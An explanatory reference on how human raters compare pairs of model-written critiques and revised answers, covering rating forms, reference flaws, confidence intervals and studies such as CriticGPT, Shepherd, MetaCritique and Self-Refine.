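# How human raters compare model-written critiques and revised answers in pairs

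## What do raters compare, and why in pairs?

In pairwise human evaluation, people called *raters* read two texts and say which is better. Researchers use it to evaluate language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of writing to produce text of their own. This reference covers comparisons between two critiques or two revised answers written by such models. Researchers learn very little from one choice, but they can combine choices over many questions to estimate which model criticises better, or which way of revising gives better answers.

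A *critique* is a text that points out flaws in an answer or confirms that it has none. The model or person who writes it is the *critic*. A *refinement* is a revised version of an answer. A model writes a critique-based refinement with the help of a critique, and a direct refinement from only the question and the old answer. These definitions follow Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, who trained models at OpenAI to write critiques and both kinds of refinement, mostly for short summaries.

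### One answer, two critiques, three revisions

In one example, a quiet king does all the work himself, and at the end of the story the narrator thanks him by name as "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarize the story's setting. The model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. It also described the king as good and active, and the narrator as a child who wonders why he is so different. The answer misses that the kingdom is inside a video game.

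The model then wrote the critique "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The revision based on this critique places the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and keeps the rest of the answer almost word for word. Another critique of the same answer was just a statement, "The story is set in a kingdom in Minecraft." The revision based on that one names the game but drops the word "medieval". The direct refinement, which the model wrote without a critique, repeats the old answer and adds a sentence about a video game without naming it.

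A researcher could ask a rater which of two critiques is better, whether a revision is better than the original answer, or which of two revisions, each written from a different critique, is better. A rater might prefer the critique that names Minecraft because it is more exact, but prefer the revision written from the vaguer critique because that revision kept "medieval". Comparing revisions also tests the model that writes them, since a good critique won't improve the answer if the model can't act on it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) therefore collected preferences on both critiques and refinements from the same three raters over 200 responses, and the raters agreed with each other more often about the refinements.

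The Minecraft case doesn't show how often revision helps, because Saunders and colleagues drew it from cases in which a person had ranked all three revisions above the original.

### What the comparisons are for

The simplest use of paired comparisons is to choose between critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared critiques of code written by human programmers, ChatGPT, and CriticGPT, a model they had trained to critique code. On code with errors that people had already caught, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 62.8% of cases.

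The researchers also used comparisons to train CriticGPT. They sampled several critiques of each answer, and contractors compared them with one another. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored higher. If raters tend to favour confident wording, for instance, the critic can learn to use it, so the quality of the comparisons affects the critic itself as well as the final results.

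Both uses stem from a problem with supervision. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, but people miss flaws in long or technical answers. To test whether critiques help, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and asked other people to find what was wrong. These readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with up to eight model-written critiques, with an uncertainty of about five points on each figure. Critiques are meant to help because checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. McAleese and colleagues say they assume that catching more bugs leads to better-trained models, because testing this directly would be expensive. A rater's preference for one critique over another is even less direct evidence that training will improve.

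### Why not simply ask for a score?

The obvious alternative is to show one critique at a time and ask for a mark, say from 1 to 7. The trouble is that a mark carries more than quality. In a simplified form,

score = *q* + *r* + *d* + *e*

where *q* is the quality of the critique, *r* the leniency of this rater on this day, *d* the effect of the particular answer under review, and *e* random error. Suppose one rater scores critic A on Monday and another scores critic B on Thursday, on different answers. The gap between their marks then mixes the difference in quality with differences in *r* and *d*. If one rater sees both critiques of one answer together, *r* and *d* enter both marks and cancel, which leaves the difference in quality plus some error.

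Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found this daily drift in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Paid online workers chatted with four dialogue models and scored them one at a time. The scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of workers changed, so the researchers had to run all four models simultaneously to make the scores comparable.

McAleese and colleagues cite work by Smith and colleagues for their claim that ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across comparisons. The work supports them on drift, but Smith and colleagues found no method that was best throughout. When two dialogue models differed mainly in the length of their replies, raters who compared whole conversations preferred the expected winner 77% of the time, against 58% when the researchers calculated a win rate from separate scores. For two models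 that differed in size, the figures were 56% from pairs and 60% from separate scores.

Later experiments mostly favour pairs, though by widely varying margins. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design, with the same experts judging the same 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's *W* from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores. The experts made about twelve times as many pairwise judgements as ratings, which could by itself have steadied the rankings, but pairs still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the counts.

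In translation, asking raters to choose the better of two texts barely improves their agreement. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the idea of judging by comparison to the psychologist Thurstone in 1927 and compare it with marking errors in one translation at a time. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree completely. When raters simply chose the better translation, alpha rose only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English, and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. It rose more, to 0.359 for English to German, when raters saw two translations together and still marked the errors in each. Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing both texts at once, whatever the rater then has to record. McAleese and colleagues similarly have contractors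 score four critiques of one answer on a single form, then derive six pairwise preferences from the scores.

Agreement is also a limited test, since raters can agree on a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It used outputs prepared to differ in quality and checked which rating method recovered the intended order. Pairwise comparisons recovered that order better than scoring against expert-written checklists, and took less time.

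One argument for scores is that differences in leniency average out over enough raters. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people used a rating scale quite differently from one another, yet a majority agreed on the rating of every item. Studies of critiques usually have only two or three raters per item, so it helps that comparing in pairs cancels *r* and *d*. Most of the evidence for this benefit comes from paintings, translations and chat. It is reasonable to infer that it extends to critiques, but these experiments did not test that.

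### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison does not show whether either side is good. The better Minecraft revision beats the original but is still mostly about the king's character and the narrator's age, which nobody asked about. A critic can win most of its comparisons because its rival is poor. Zhao and colleagues point out that preferences give an order in arbitrary units, so they had to bring back the ratings on which the experts agreed to set what a 2 or a 4 means.

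The winner of a comparison can still be poor, so some studies also record whether the options are good or bad. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners could pick a winner or answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which studies models that simulate judges' questions, reports a "bad rate" for each model beside its win rate, so readers can see when a model has beaten only poor rivals.

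Comparing in pairs can also exaggerate the most visible differences. Smith and colleagues suspect that this explains the large gap between their two methods when reply length differed, because the longer reply is obvious when the two are side by side. Cancelling *r* doesn't remove this effect, since a preference for long text favours only one side of the pair. Critiques also vary in length, and McAleese and colleagues found that longer ones list more real bugs and more imaginary ones.

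Comparing texts in pairs can also take more work than scoring them. Fifty texts need only fifty scores, but they make 1,225 possible pairs. This isn't a problem when two critics review the same set of answers, because raters make only one comparison per answer, between its two critiques.

### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is the set of rules that raters follow. A recent example comes from *ActReview* (2026), which trained a model to write reviews of scientific papers, a task similar to writing critiques.

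Each comparison uses one *item*, which is a question with its answer or, in ActReview, a paper extract with the weakness that the review should address. The human evaluation used 200 items. An item may also include a *reference flaw*, a known flaw that raters see so they can check whether a critique identifies it.

Two *raters*, both with graduate-level training and experience of peer review, judged each ActReview item. Raters' backgrounds and their stake in the result both matter. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically gave critiques they had written themselves higher marks than independent raters did, so no contractor rated their own work in the evaluation.

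*Blinding* means that raters do not know which model or person wrote which text. They may still recognise a model by its style, for example if they have already seen many of its verbose outputs. *Random left-right order* means that chance decides the position of each text. Some raters lean towards whichever text they read first, and randomising the order makes this bias affect both systems about equally, so it adds noise without favouring either.

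The *instruction* defines "better" for raters. Smith and colleagues asked raters in one condition which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, and in another which reply sounded more human. For critiques, the instruction has to specify how to weigh an invented flaw against a missed one, and the rating forms that do this vary widely.

The *permitted outcomes* are the answers a rater may give. ActReview's raters could choose either side or a tie. Smith and colleagues required raters to choose one of two replies, while Song and colleagues offered five grades, from one side being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Rules for ties affect the final figures more than a reader might expect.

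### Sample size, intervals and p-values

The items in a study are a sample from a much larger set that researchers could have used, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. The *sample size* is the number of items. If two raters each judge the same 200 items, they produce 400 judgements, but the sample size is still 200. Adding raters makes the verdict on each item steadier but does not widen the range of questions tested.

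Suppose critic A wins 60% of its comparisons against critic B, with no ties, in both a small study (12 of 20) and a larger one (120 of 200). A *confidence interval* is a range around such a figure that shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved it. Researchers usually choose a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 12 of 20, a standard approximation gives a range from about 39% to 81%, so A could be clearly worse than B or far better. For 120 of 200, the range is about 53% to 67%. Ten times the data makes the interval only about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

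An interval's width depends partly on its confidence level. McAleese and colleagues give an interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for CriticGPT's 62.8% preference rate, but this is a 69% interval, which extends roughly one standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on each side. Assuming a bell curve, a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. That range still supports a preference for CriticGPT, but the estimate is less precise than the printed range first suggests.

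A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction, if there were no real difference between the two critics and each comparison were the toss of a fair coin. For 12 wins in 20, the p-value is about 0.50. For 120 in 200, it is about 0.006. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

A large p-value does not show that the two critics are equally good, and the p-value is not the probability that they are. Song and colleagues treated two translation systems as similar in quality when a test on automatic scores gave p above 0.05. That is a serviceable way to pick pairs that will be hard to tell apart, but it would be weak evidence of equality, because a real difference can also produce a large p-value when the sample is small. Critic A's 12 wins in 20 would be an example if its true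 win rate were 60%.

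## What are raters of critiques asked to judge?

When explaining their method, McAleese and colleagues ask which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better. One, called here the *mixed critique*, correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other, the *minor critique*, makes two small, fair complaints but doesn't mention the serious bug.

The answer depends on what a reader gains from each true point and loses from each false one. Let *v* be the value of learning about the serious bug, *m* the value of learning about one small flaw, and *c* the cost of checking a false claim or, worse, acting on it. The mixed critique is better when

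*v* − *c* > 2*m*

A programmer who is about to release the program will set *v* very high. A beginner who can't check the claims and might "repair" a line that works has reason to set *c* high. Two raters can therefore agree on every fact about the critiques and still choose differently. Researchers can reduce such disagreement by telling raters what to value, and have done so in quite different ways.

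### Helpful, or clearly helpful

Saunders and colleagues asked raters to judge, yes or no, whether each critique was *helpful*, meaning that it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming of the answer. Each rater read a passage, several questions about it, one model-written answer to each question, and 8 to 16 model-written critiques of each answer, then marked the helpful critiques. If a rater found no helpful critiques of an answer, they then judged whether one could exist. This extra question let the researchers tell whether the critic had missed a flaw or the answer had none.

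Raters here judge each critique by itself. Researchers then compare critics by the share of each one's critiques that raters marked as helpful. Saunders and colleagues also had raters rank the helpful critiques of an answer but did not use the rankings.

People who wrote critiques were told to raise only one issue in each. Under that rule, the mixed critique would split into one helpful critique and one unhelpful one, and the minor critique would split into two helpful ones. The minor critique would score higher, with two out of two rated helpful instead of one out of two, because a yes-or-no question gives a trivial flaw the same credit as a serious one.

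To check that their model was not just nitpicking, Saunders and colleagues sometimes also asked whether a critique was *clearly helpful*, meaning unambiguously helpful and not nit-picky. On that question the mixed critique would score one out of two and the minor critique zero, so adding the word "clearly" reverses their order. On answers in which people had found flaws, raters judged the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of models without this training, but less often than critiques written by people.

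In some rounds, raters also graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical. Saunders and colleagues intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one before, but they did not add up the grades. They used the levels to describe which flaws people found with a model's help, and most of the additional flaws found this way were minor.

### Putting the verdict first

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, started instead by asking whether the critic detects that the answer is wrong. They trained a small model, also called Shepherd, to critique answers on many subjects and compared it with ChatGPT and two other small models, Alpaca and SelFee, on 352 test cases.

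Under their short pairwise instruction, the judge sees two pieces of feedback on one answer and decides which "can point out key errors contained in the answer or provide constructive suggestions". The judge can say that the first is significantly better, that the second is, or that neither is. The word "key" favours the mixed critique. The instruction doesn't mention false claims, so *c* counts only if the judge thinks of it.

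They also wrote a rubric for scores from 1 to 7. The rater first checks whether the feedback correctly says if the answer is right or wrong. If it doesn't, it gets 1 to 3; otherwise it gets 4 to 7. The details of the answer's errors matter only within the upper range. Feedback on a wrong answer gets a 5 if it says the answer is wrong but misses the important errors, a 6 if it points them out, and a 7 if it also gives very actionable suggestions. Feedback on a correct answer can also get a 7 if it confirms that the answer is correct and adds very useful suggestions.

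In one example, the question asks for great investments with "no risk at all", and the answer recommends the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate. Alpaca's critique praised the answer and would earn a 2 under the rubric. ChatGPT's critique called the answer incorrect because every investment carries some risk. Shepherd's also called it inaccurate, and suggested safer choices such as government bonds and certificates of deposit. Both of these critiques would pass the first step, but Shepherd's is the stronger candidate for a 7 because its advice is easier to act on.

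The mixed critique would get at least a 6 if it made clear that the program was wrong. The minor critique would get a 5 if it did the same, but only a 2 or 3 if its small complaints left the impression that the program basically worked. The rubric has no deduction for a false claim about a detail.

Putting the verdict first has a drawback, because a critic can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in models that critique two answers and then choose the better one. They counted a critique as unreliable if its core argument agreed poorly with a human critique of the same pair. In one of their trained models, about 17% of the correct choices came with an unreliable critique. The figure was about 26% when they trained the model without rewarding the quality of its critiques. Another language model, GPT-5.5, judged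 the agreement, so these figures include its mistakes, but they still suggest that a correct verdict does not reliably indicate a sound critique.

The scores in *Shepherd* also show a difference that does not appear in an overall comparison. Shepherd and ChatGPT came out about even in the human evaluation, but Shepherd received more 7s and more 2s, meaning that it gave very useful advice more often and also misjudged the answer more often.

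Wang and colleagues don't make clear how they obtained the human win rates. They describe crowd workers scoring feedback from 1 to 7, with the feedback from all the models shown side by side, but they caption the pairwise instruction as the one for both GPT-4 and human evaluation. The win rates could come from direct choices or from comparing scores, and the two methods can give different results. A rater who gives one critique a 6 and the other a 5 produces a win by score, but might have said that neither was significantly better if asked to choose directly.

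Another problem for Wang and colleagues was that, even with perfect instructions, a rater could search carefully and still not know whether a correction was right. In one test case, an answer attributes the body odour of elderly people to a compound called nonenal, and the feedback corrects this to nonanal. According to the Wikipedia passage they quote, one study pointed to a form of nonenal, while another failed to detect it and found raised levels of nonanal instead.

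### Four critiques on one form

McAleese and colleagues handle cases like the opening one by asking about each part separately. Contractors scored four critiques together, answering six questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing who or what had written the critiques. The table shows how a rater would probably mark the two critiques from the opening case if the program had only one serious bug and the rater knew about it.

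| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 | Mixed critique | Minor critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | definitely missed | definitely included | 7 | 1 |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned | 7 | 1 |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | no | yes | 1 | 7 |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | no | yes | 7 | 1 |
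| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise | similar | similar |
| Overall, how good is it relative to the others? | the worst | the best | open | open |

The last row, the overall score, is still left to the rater's judgement. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks, but the form has no rule for weighing accuracy against missed bugs. The other rows let readers of the results see the reasons behind an overall score. The researchers could also derive a separate preference from each row, so one critic can do better than another on comprehensiveness but worse on fake problems.

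In the first four rows, a 4 means "I'm unsure", so the scale measures the rater's confidence, not quantity. A critique with one invented bug and a critique with five would both get a 7 for fake problems. This row therefore doesn't distinguish a critic that invents one bug per critique from one that invents many, although a reader would find the second far more tiresome.

Contractors also wrote a short rationale for their ratings, and a more experienced contractor reviewed a random 14% of the typical contractor's tasks.

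### Flaws that the researchers already know

The first row of the form works only if someone knows about a bug, called a *reference flaw*, before the rating starts. The rater then doesn't have to do the hardest part of the job, finding out what is wrong with the answer.

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people wrote misleading summaries, recorded the flaws they had planted, and checked readers' critiques against them. The researchers worried that readers who saw many model-written critiques might simply accept false ones, so the summary writers also judged whether each reader's critique was valid. Readers who had help produced 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 for readers who had none. The writers accepted 71% of the critiques from readers with help and 73% from those without, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

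McAleese and colleagues turned this into a routine that they call tampering:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. The contractor runs a model critic on the code, and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.
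4. Contractors compare critiques of the altered code with the description of the bug in front of them.

Tampering with the code helps because many ordinary answers contain no severe flaw, and comparing critiques of them reveals little about a critic's ability to find one. Raters may also miss what a critique leaves out or be unable to check an obscure claim, and style then has more influence on their choice. A description of the bug gives them at least one point on which the critiques can be plainly right or wrong, and raters agreed with each other more often when they had one. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without any tampered code did much worse in automatic tests.

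A reference flaw also narrows what raters look for. A critique gets no credit in the first row for pointing out a real bug that the contractor never noticed. The question about other severe problems could make up for this, but only if the rater recognises that the bug is real, which is the difficulty the reference flaw was meant to remove.

Inserted bugs also differ from the ones that models produce by themselves. The researchers collected natural errors from tasks in which an earlier rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These natural bugs were less severe on average. They were also easier for people to find, as expected, since a rater had already found each one. Most of CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs. A version without the later search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among inserted bugs, so testing it only on inserted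 bugs would overstate its performance.

### Why 63% on one kind of bug and over 80% on the other

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The human critics came from the pool of contractors who produce training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of around fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why these lost to the models' critiques, and attributed most of the gap to three causes. The most important was that people wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some bugs. The researchers think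 some people could surely beat these models.

At least two things could explain the difference between the two rates. People miss inserted bugs more often, which puts their critiques at a disadvantage in the comparison, and CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs. How the bugs were selected also matters. Every natural bug in the test had been found by a person, which favours human critics. Contractors chose inserted bugs that a model would sometimes miss, which works against model critics, yet the models won by more on those bugs. Neither rate describes ordinary code, where nobody knows in advance whether there is a bug, but the 63% for natural bugs is probably the better guide to practice because those bugs are real.

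Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the models' critiques, including CriticGPT's. Raters knew that they should penalise both flaws but still preferred the models' critiques overall. This is like mostly choosing the mixed critique in the opening case.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

Since longer critiques catch more real bugs but also invent more, McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust this balance without retraining the model. CriticGPT begins each comment by quoting a piece of the code. The search procedure forces it to start another quotation, samples several continuations, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and repeats this until it has 28 candidate critiques. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

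reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. A higher λ produces longer critiques. The four settings they tried gave between two and five quoted passages on average, and the CriticGPT in the main results used a setting that gave about four. The 63% therefore belongs to one setting of the dial, and a terser or wordier CriticGPT might have done better or worse with the same raters.

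A single preference rate is a poor guide to the right setting. McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and produced fewer nitpicks and false claims. On natural bugs, however, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided humans in 60.4% of comparisons, against 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The teams' greater accuracy showed up only in the separate questions on the form, not in the overall preference.

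The researchers say they do not know which balance would be best for training, and they considered it too expensive to train models with help from each version of the critic and compare them. Until someone does this, the weight raters should give to a false claim is partly a guess.

### What the newer instructions changed

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give more detail about what a critique is for. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, raters chose the critique that was more "accurate, thorough, clear and constructive" for the model that would revise the answer, and were told to look especially at the suggestions for improvement. This purpose gives *c* a more definite meaning, since a false claim can lead the model to change something that was right. The four qualities can still conflict, because accuracy favours the minor critique while thoroughness favours the mixed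 one. Raters who preferred one critique also had to name the quality that mattered most, which showed how they had resolved the conflict, but those who recorded a tie gave no reason.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) gives a firmer instruction about small flaws, although it is for people who write critiques, not people who compare them. The writers reviewed two answers to a question about a text. They had to put errors that affect the final judgement first and could leave out minor issues altogether, which sets *m* close to zero. The researchers started with fixed templates for the critiques but dropped them because the writers found them inflexible and burdensome, so there seems to be a limit to how much structure people will tolerate.

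The form in *ActReview* falls between one overall choice and a long list of scores. Raters compared two reviews of a paper and gave separate verdicts on technical accuracy, on depth and constructiveness, and overall. In one of the two tasks they also judged how specific and well grounded the reviews were, and in the other, how easy they were to act on. In the opening case, the minor critique would win on accuracy and the mixed critique on depth. The overall verdict would still depend on the rater, as with CriticGPT's form, but readers could see which critique did better on each criterion.

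### Judging one claim at a time

Another approach avoids the overall choice by splitting each critique into single claims. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, call their version MetaCritique. They start with a reference answer and a reference critique, which is meant to list everything that a good critique of the answer should mention. They then split both the reference critique and the critique under test into the smallest statements that make sense independently, and calculate three numbers:

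precision = true claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers ÷ all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a critic invents flaws, and recall falls when it misses real ones. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. With this method, a rater judges whether each claim is true and whether the critique covers each point in the reference, and no longer has to decide which critique is better.

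That makes the rater's task easier, but the values in the opening inequality now depend on who writes the reference and how finely they divide it. If the reference lists only the serious bug, the mixed critique has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, and the minor critique gets 0 because it covers nothing in the reference. If the reference also lists the two small flaws, the mixed critique falls to 0.40 and the minor critique rises to 0.80, because every claim has the same weight, however serious the flaw.

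In MetaCritique, GPT-4 normally writes the references, splits the critiques into claims and judges the claims. To test its judgements, Sun and colleagues had two postgraduate students judge the claims in critiques of 100 answers, while a third checked their work. GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% to 89% of claims, about as often as another student did. The researchers also checked whether MetaCritique picked the better of two critiques, but they defined the better critique as the one with the higher F1 from the students' labels. This test shows that GPT-4 can carry out the scoring, but not that people would prefer the critique with the higher F1. Human judges did tend to prefer answers revised with the critique that MetaCritique had ranked higher, which is somewhat more independent support.

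The scores follow the same pattern as in code review. Human critiques had the highest precision of the five critics in the ranking, at 83%, against 76% for AUTO-J, an open model. AUTO-J had the highest recall, at 71%, against 61% for people. On F1, AUTO-J came first and the human critics fourth, so whether people or models write better critiques here depends on the measure. The human critiques that the students labelled contained about three claims each, and the model-written ones about eight. Sun and colleagues chose not to compare human and model critiques in pairs, because differences in writing style might mislead the judges.

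Recall is a weaker measure for creative work because two good editors may suggest quite different changes to a story, and no reference can list every useful suggestion. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless uses references for creative writing. Three annotators separately assess two pieces of writing, and a language model merges their points into a checklist, removing vague statements and resolving conflicts. Another model then matches the critique under test to the checklist one point at a time, so that one broad remark can't count as a match for several specific points. Combining three annotators' points makes the checklist fuller, but resolving their conflicts may remove reasonable disagreements.

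Precision can also mean different things. Sun and colleagues count a claim as correct if it is true. One scoring method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts a claim as correct only if it matches something in a human critique. Under that rule, a critic loses as much precision for finding a real bug the human missed as for inventing one.

Li and colleagues have the opposite problem. They train one model to list the points that a good critique should cover, using human critiques as examples, and a second model to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. Their formula is

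F1 = 2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

where *m* is now the number of matched points, *u* the number missing and *e* the number that the critique gets wrong. An error counts only if it concerns a point on the list. If the list contains just the serious bug, the mixed critique gets a perfect score of 1, and its false claim costs it nothing.

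## How are refined answers compared with the originals?

A checklist may not penalize a critique for a false claim, but a model that acts on the claim can turn a right answer into a wrong one. To catch this, researchers have a model use the critique to revise the answer, then ask raters to judge the revised answer instead of the critique. Raters then don't have to guess how useful the critique would be. But the result also depends on the model that revises the answer, called the *reviser* here, and on the text the revised answer is compared with.

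### Four possible opponents

If a rater prefers the revised Minecraft summary to the original, the critique may be the reason. But the model might have noticed on a second look, without the critique, that the summary left out the video game, or it might have mentioned the game in a completely new attempt. Researchers can separate these possibilities by also comparing the revised summary with a revision written without the critique and with a new attempt.

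| Opponent of the critique-based refinement | What a win suggests |
|---|---|
| The original answer | The whole procedure improved the answer, for whatever reason |
| A direct refinement of the same answer | The critique added something to a second look |
| The best of several fresh answers | Revising was a better use of computing time than starting again |
| A refinement based on another critic's critique | This critic's critiques were more useful to this reviser |

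Beating the original is usually the easiest of these tests, and it is the weakest evidence for the critique. Some results in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* show how misleading this comparison can be. Five of Meta's LLaMA models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters, revised their own answers, and GPT-4 compared each revised answer with the original. Each score below is an average that counts a win as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, so 50 means that revision made no difference overall.

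| Model | Direct refinement | Refinement with the model's own critique |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.7 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 87.5 | 85.5 |

Every score is above 50, including those in the left-hand column, where the models revised their answers without critiques. LLaMA-3-70B has the highest score with critiques (right-hand column), but it did slightly better without them. Only LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B benefited from their own critiques, by four to six points. GPT-4 made these judgements, not people, and differences of a point or two may be noise, but most of the gain over the original clearly came from revising the answer rather than from the critiques.

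LLaMA-2-7B reached 78.9 when it revised with critiques by the stronger LLaMA-3-70B, twenty points above its direct refinements. This is good evidence that critiques can carry useful information from a strong model to a weak one, but it doesn't show that a model gains much by criticising itself.

### Critiques that helped only after selection

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models write summaries and then refine them, either using their own critiques or directly, without a critique. They measured how often each kind of refinement beat the same model's original summary.

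Raters therefore never compared the two kinds of refinement directly, which loses some information. Suppose that both revisions of the Minecraft summary name the game but only one keeps the word "medieval". If both are better than the original, each counts as a win, even though a rater who saw them together would clearly prefer one.

Saunders and colleagues tested revision under two rules. Under the first, which they call forced refinement, the model had to submit its revision even if the original was perfect. Under the second, the model could keep the original. It estimated the probability that each version contained a flaw and submitted the one with the lower estimate.

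Letting a model keep the original answer can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model revises 100 summaries, making 45 better and 40 worse and leaving 15 about the same. If it identifies 30 of the 40 bad revisions and keeps the originals instead, it ends up with 45 wins, 10 losses and 45 ties, even though its revisions are no better. Allowing this is a more realistic test of the whole system, but forced refinement shows more about what critiques do to an answer. When forced to refine, the smallest models were exceptionally bad at revising with a critique. When allowed to keep the original, the larger models clearly improved on their originals with both kinds of refinement.

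Critique-based refinements appeared to do better than direct ones, but only when the researchers selected the critique from several samples. The model scored how likely each critique was to be helpful, and the reviser used the one with the highest score. Sampling more critiques seemed to help further, although Saunders and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy.

Selection is itself an advantage, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers also drew eight direct refinements of each answer and kept the one the model rated least likely to be flawed. Selection made the direct refinements stronger, and possibly better than the critique-based ones. A third baseline was the best of eight new answers, which took roughly as much computing as selecting critiques and revising. The critique-based refinements did about as well as this baseline. Saunders and colleagues found this mildly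 surprising, since a new answer can avoid a bad start that a revision sometimes can't overcome.

These experiments provide fairly modest support for self-critique. A well-chosen critique seems to contain something the reviser can use, but putting the same effort into more attempts may work just as well.

### Self-Refine and its missing counts

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, reported larger gains from repeating the cycle. Their model writes an answer, gives itself feedback, revises, and repeats this up to four times, without extra training. They prompt the model to name the phrase to change and suggest how to change it. For example, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, the model points to the loop and recommends the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

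For three tasks, Madaan and colleagues themselves compared the model's refined answers with its ordinary first answers, which they label "Direct", meaning unrefined. For each pair, they read the instruction and chose the output that fitted it better, without knowing which method had produced which.

| Task | Refined answer preferred | First answer preferred | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment | 75.00% | 21.43% | 3.57% |
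| Inventing an acronym for a title | 44.59% | 12.16% | 43.24% |
| Replying in a conversation | 47.58% | 19.66% | 32.76% |

The caption gives 150 examples for each dataset, but the first row can't come from 150 single judgements, because 75% of 150 is 112.5. The row fits 28 pairs (21 wins, 6 losses and 1 tie) or any multiple of 28, and the multiple nearest to 150 is 140. The acronym row fits 74 or 148 pairs. Perhaps the judges started with 150 examples and dropped a few, but Madaan and colleagues don't give the counts.

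The conversation row is easier to reconstruct. It fits 290 comparisons, with 138 wins, 57 losses and 95 ties. A separate table gives results for GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 100 randomly chosen conversations. The refined replies won 36, 48 and 54 times, or 138 in total, and the first replies won 23, 18 and 16 times, or 57 in total. The ties add up to 121 instead of 95, but the ChatGPT column contains an obvious mistake, since its three entries add up to 116. If it had 24 ties instead of 50, all the totals would match the conversation row.

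So the conversation row probably pools three models' replies to about 100 conversations. In that case, the number of items is closer to 100 than to 150 or 290.

The uncertainty affects how precise the results are more than which version they favor. For the rewritten reviews, the 95% interval around 75% would run from about 57% to 87% with 28 pairs, and from about 67% to 81% with 140. Even 21 wins against 6 losses would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good (*p* is about 0.006).

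Madaan and colleagues also tested whether their method wins only because it makes more attempts. ChatGPT produced four first answers to each question, and the refined answer counted as better only if people preferred it to all four. Even by this standard, the refined answers won more often. This result supports revision over repeated sampling more strongly than the results of Saunders and colleagues do. The difference may come from the tasks, because a review can become more negative with every round, while a short factual summary has less room for improvement.

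The researchers tested whether the feedback mattered by having the model revise without it. In one automatic test on slow programs, the model's first attempts made 9.7% of them faster. Two rounds of revision raised this to 10.4% without feedback and 15.6% with it, so most of the improvement in this case depended on the feedback. No people judged these programs, but human ratings would add little because a computer can measure speed directly.

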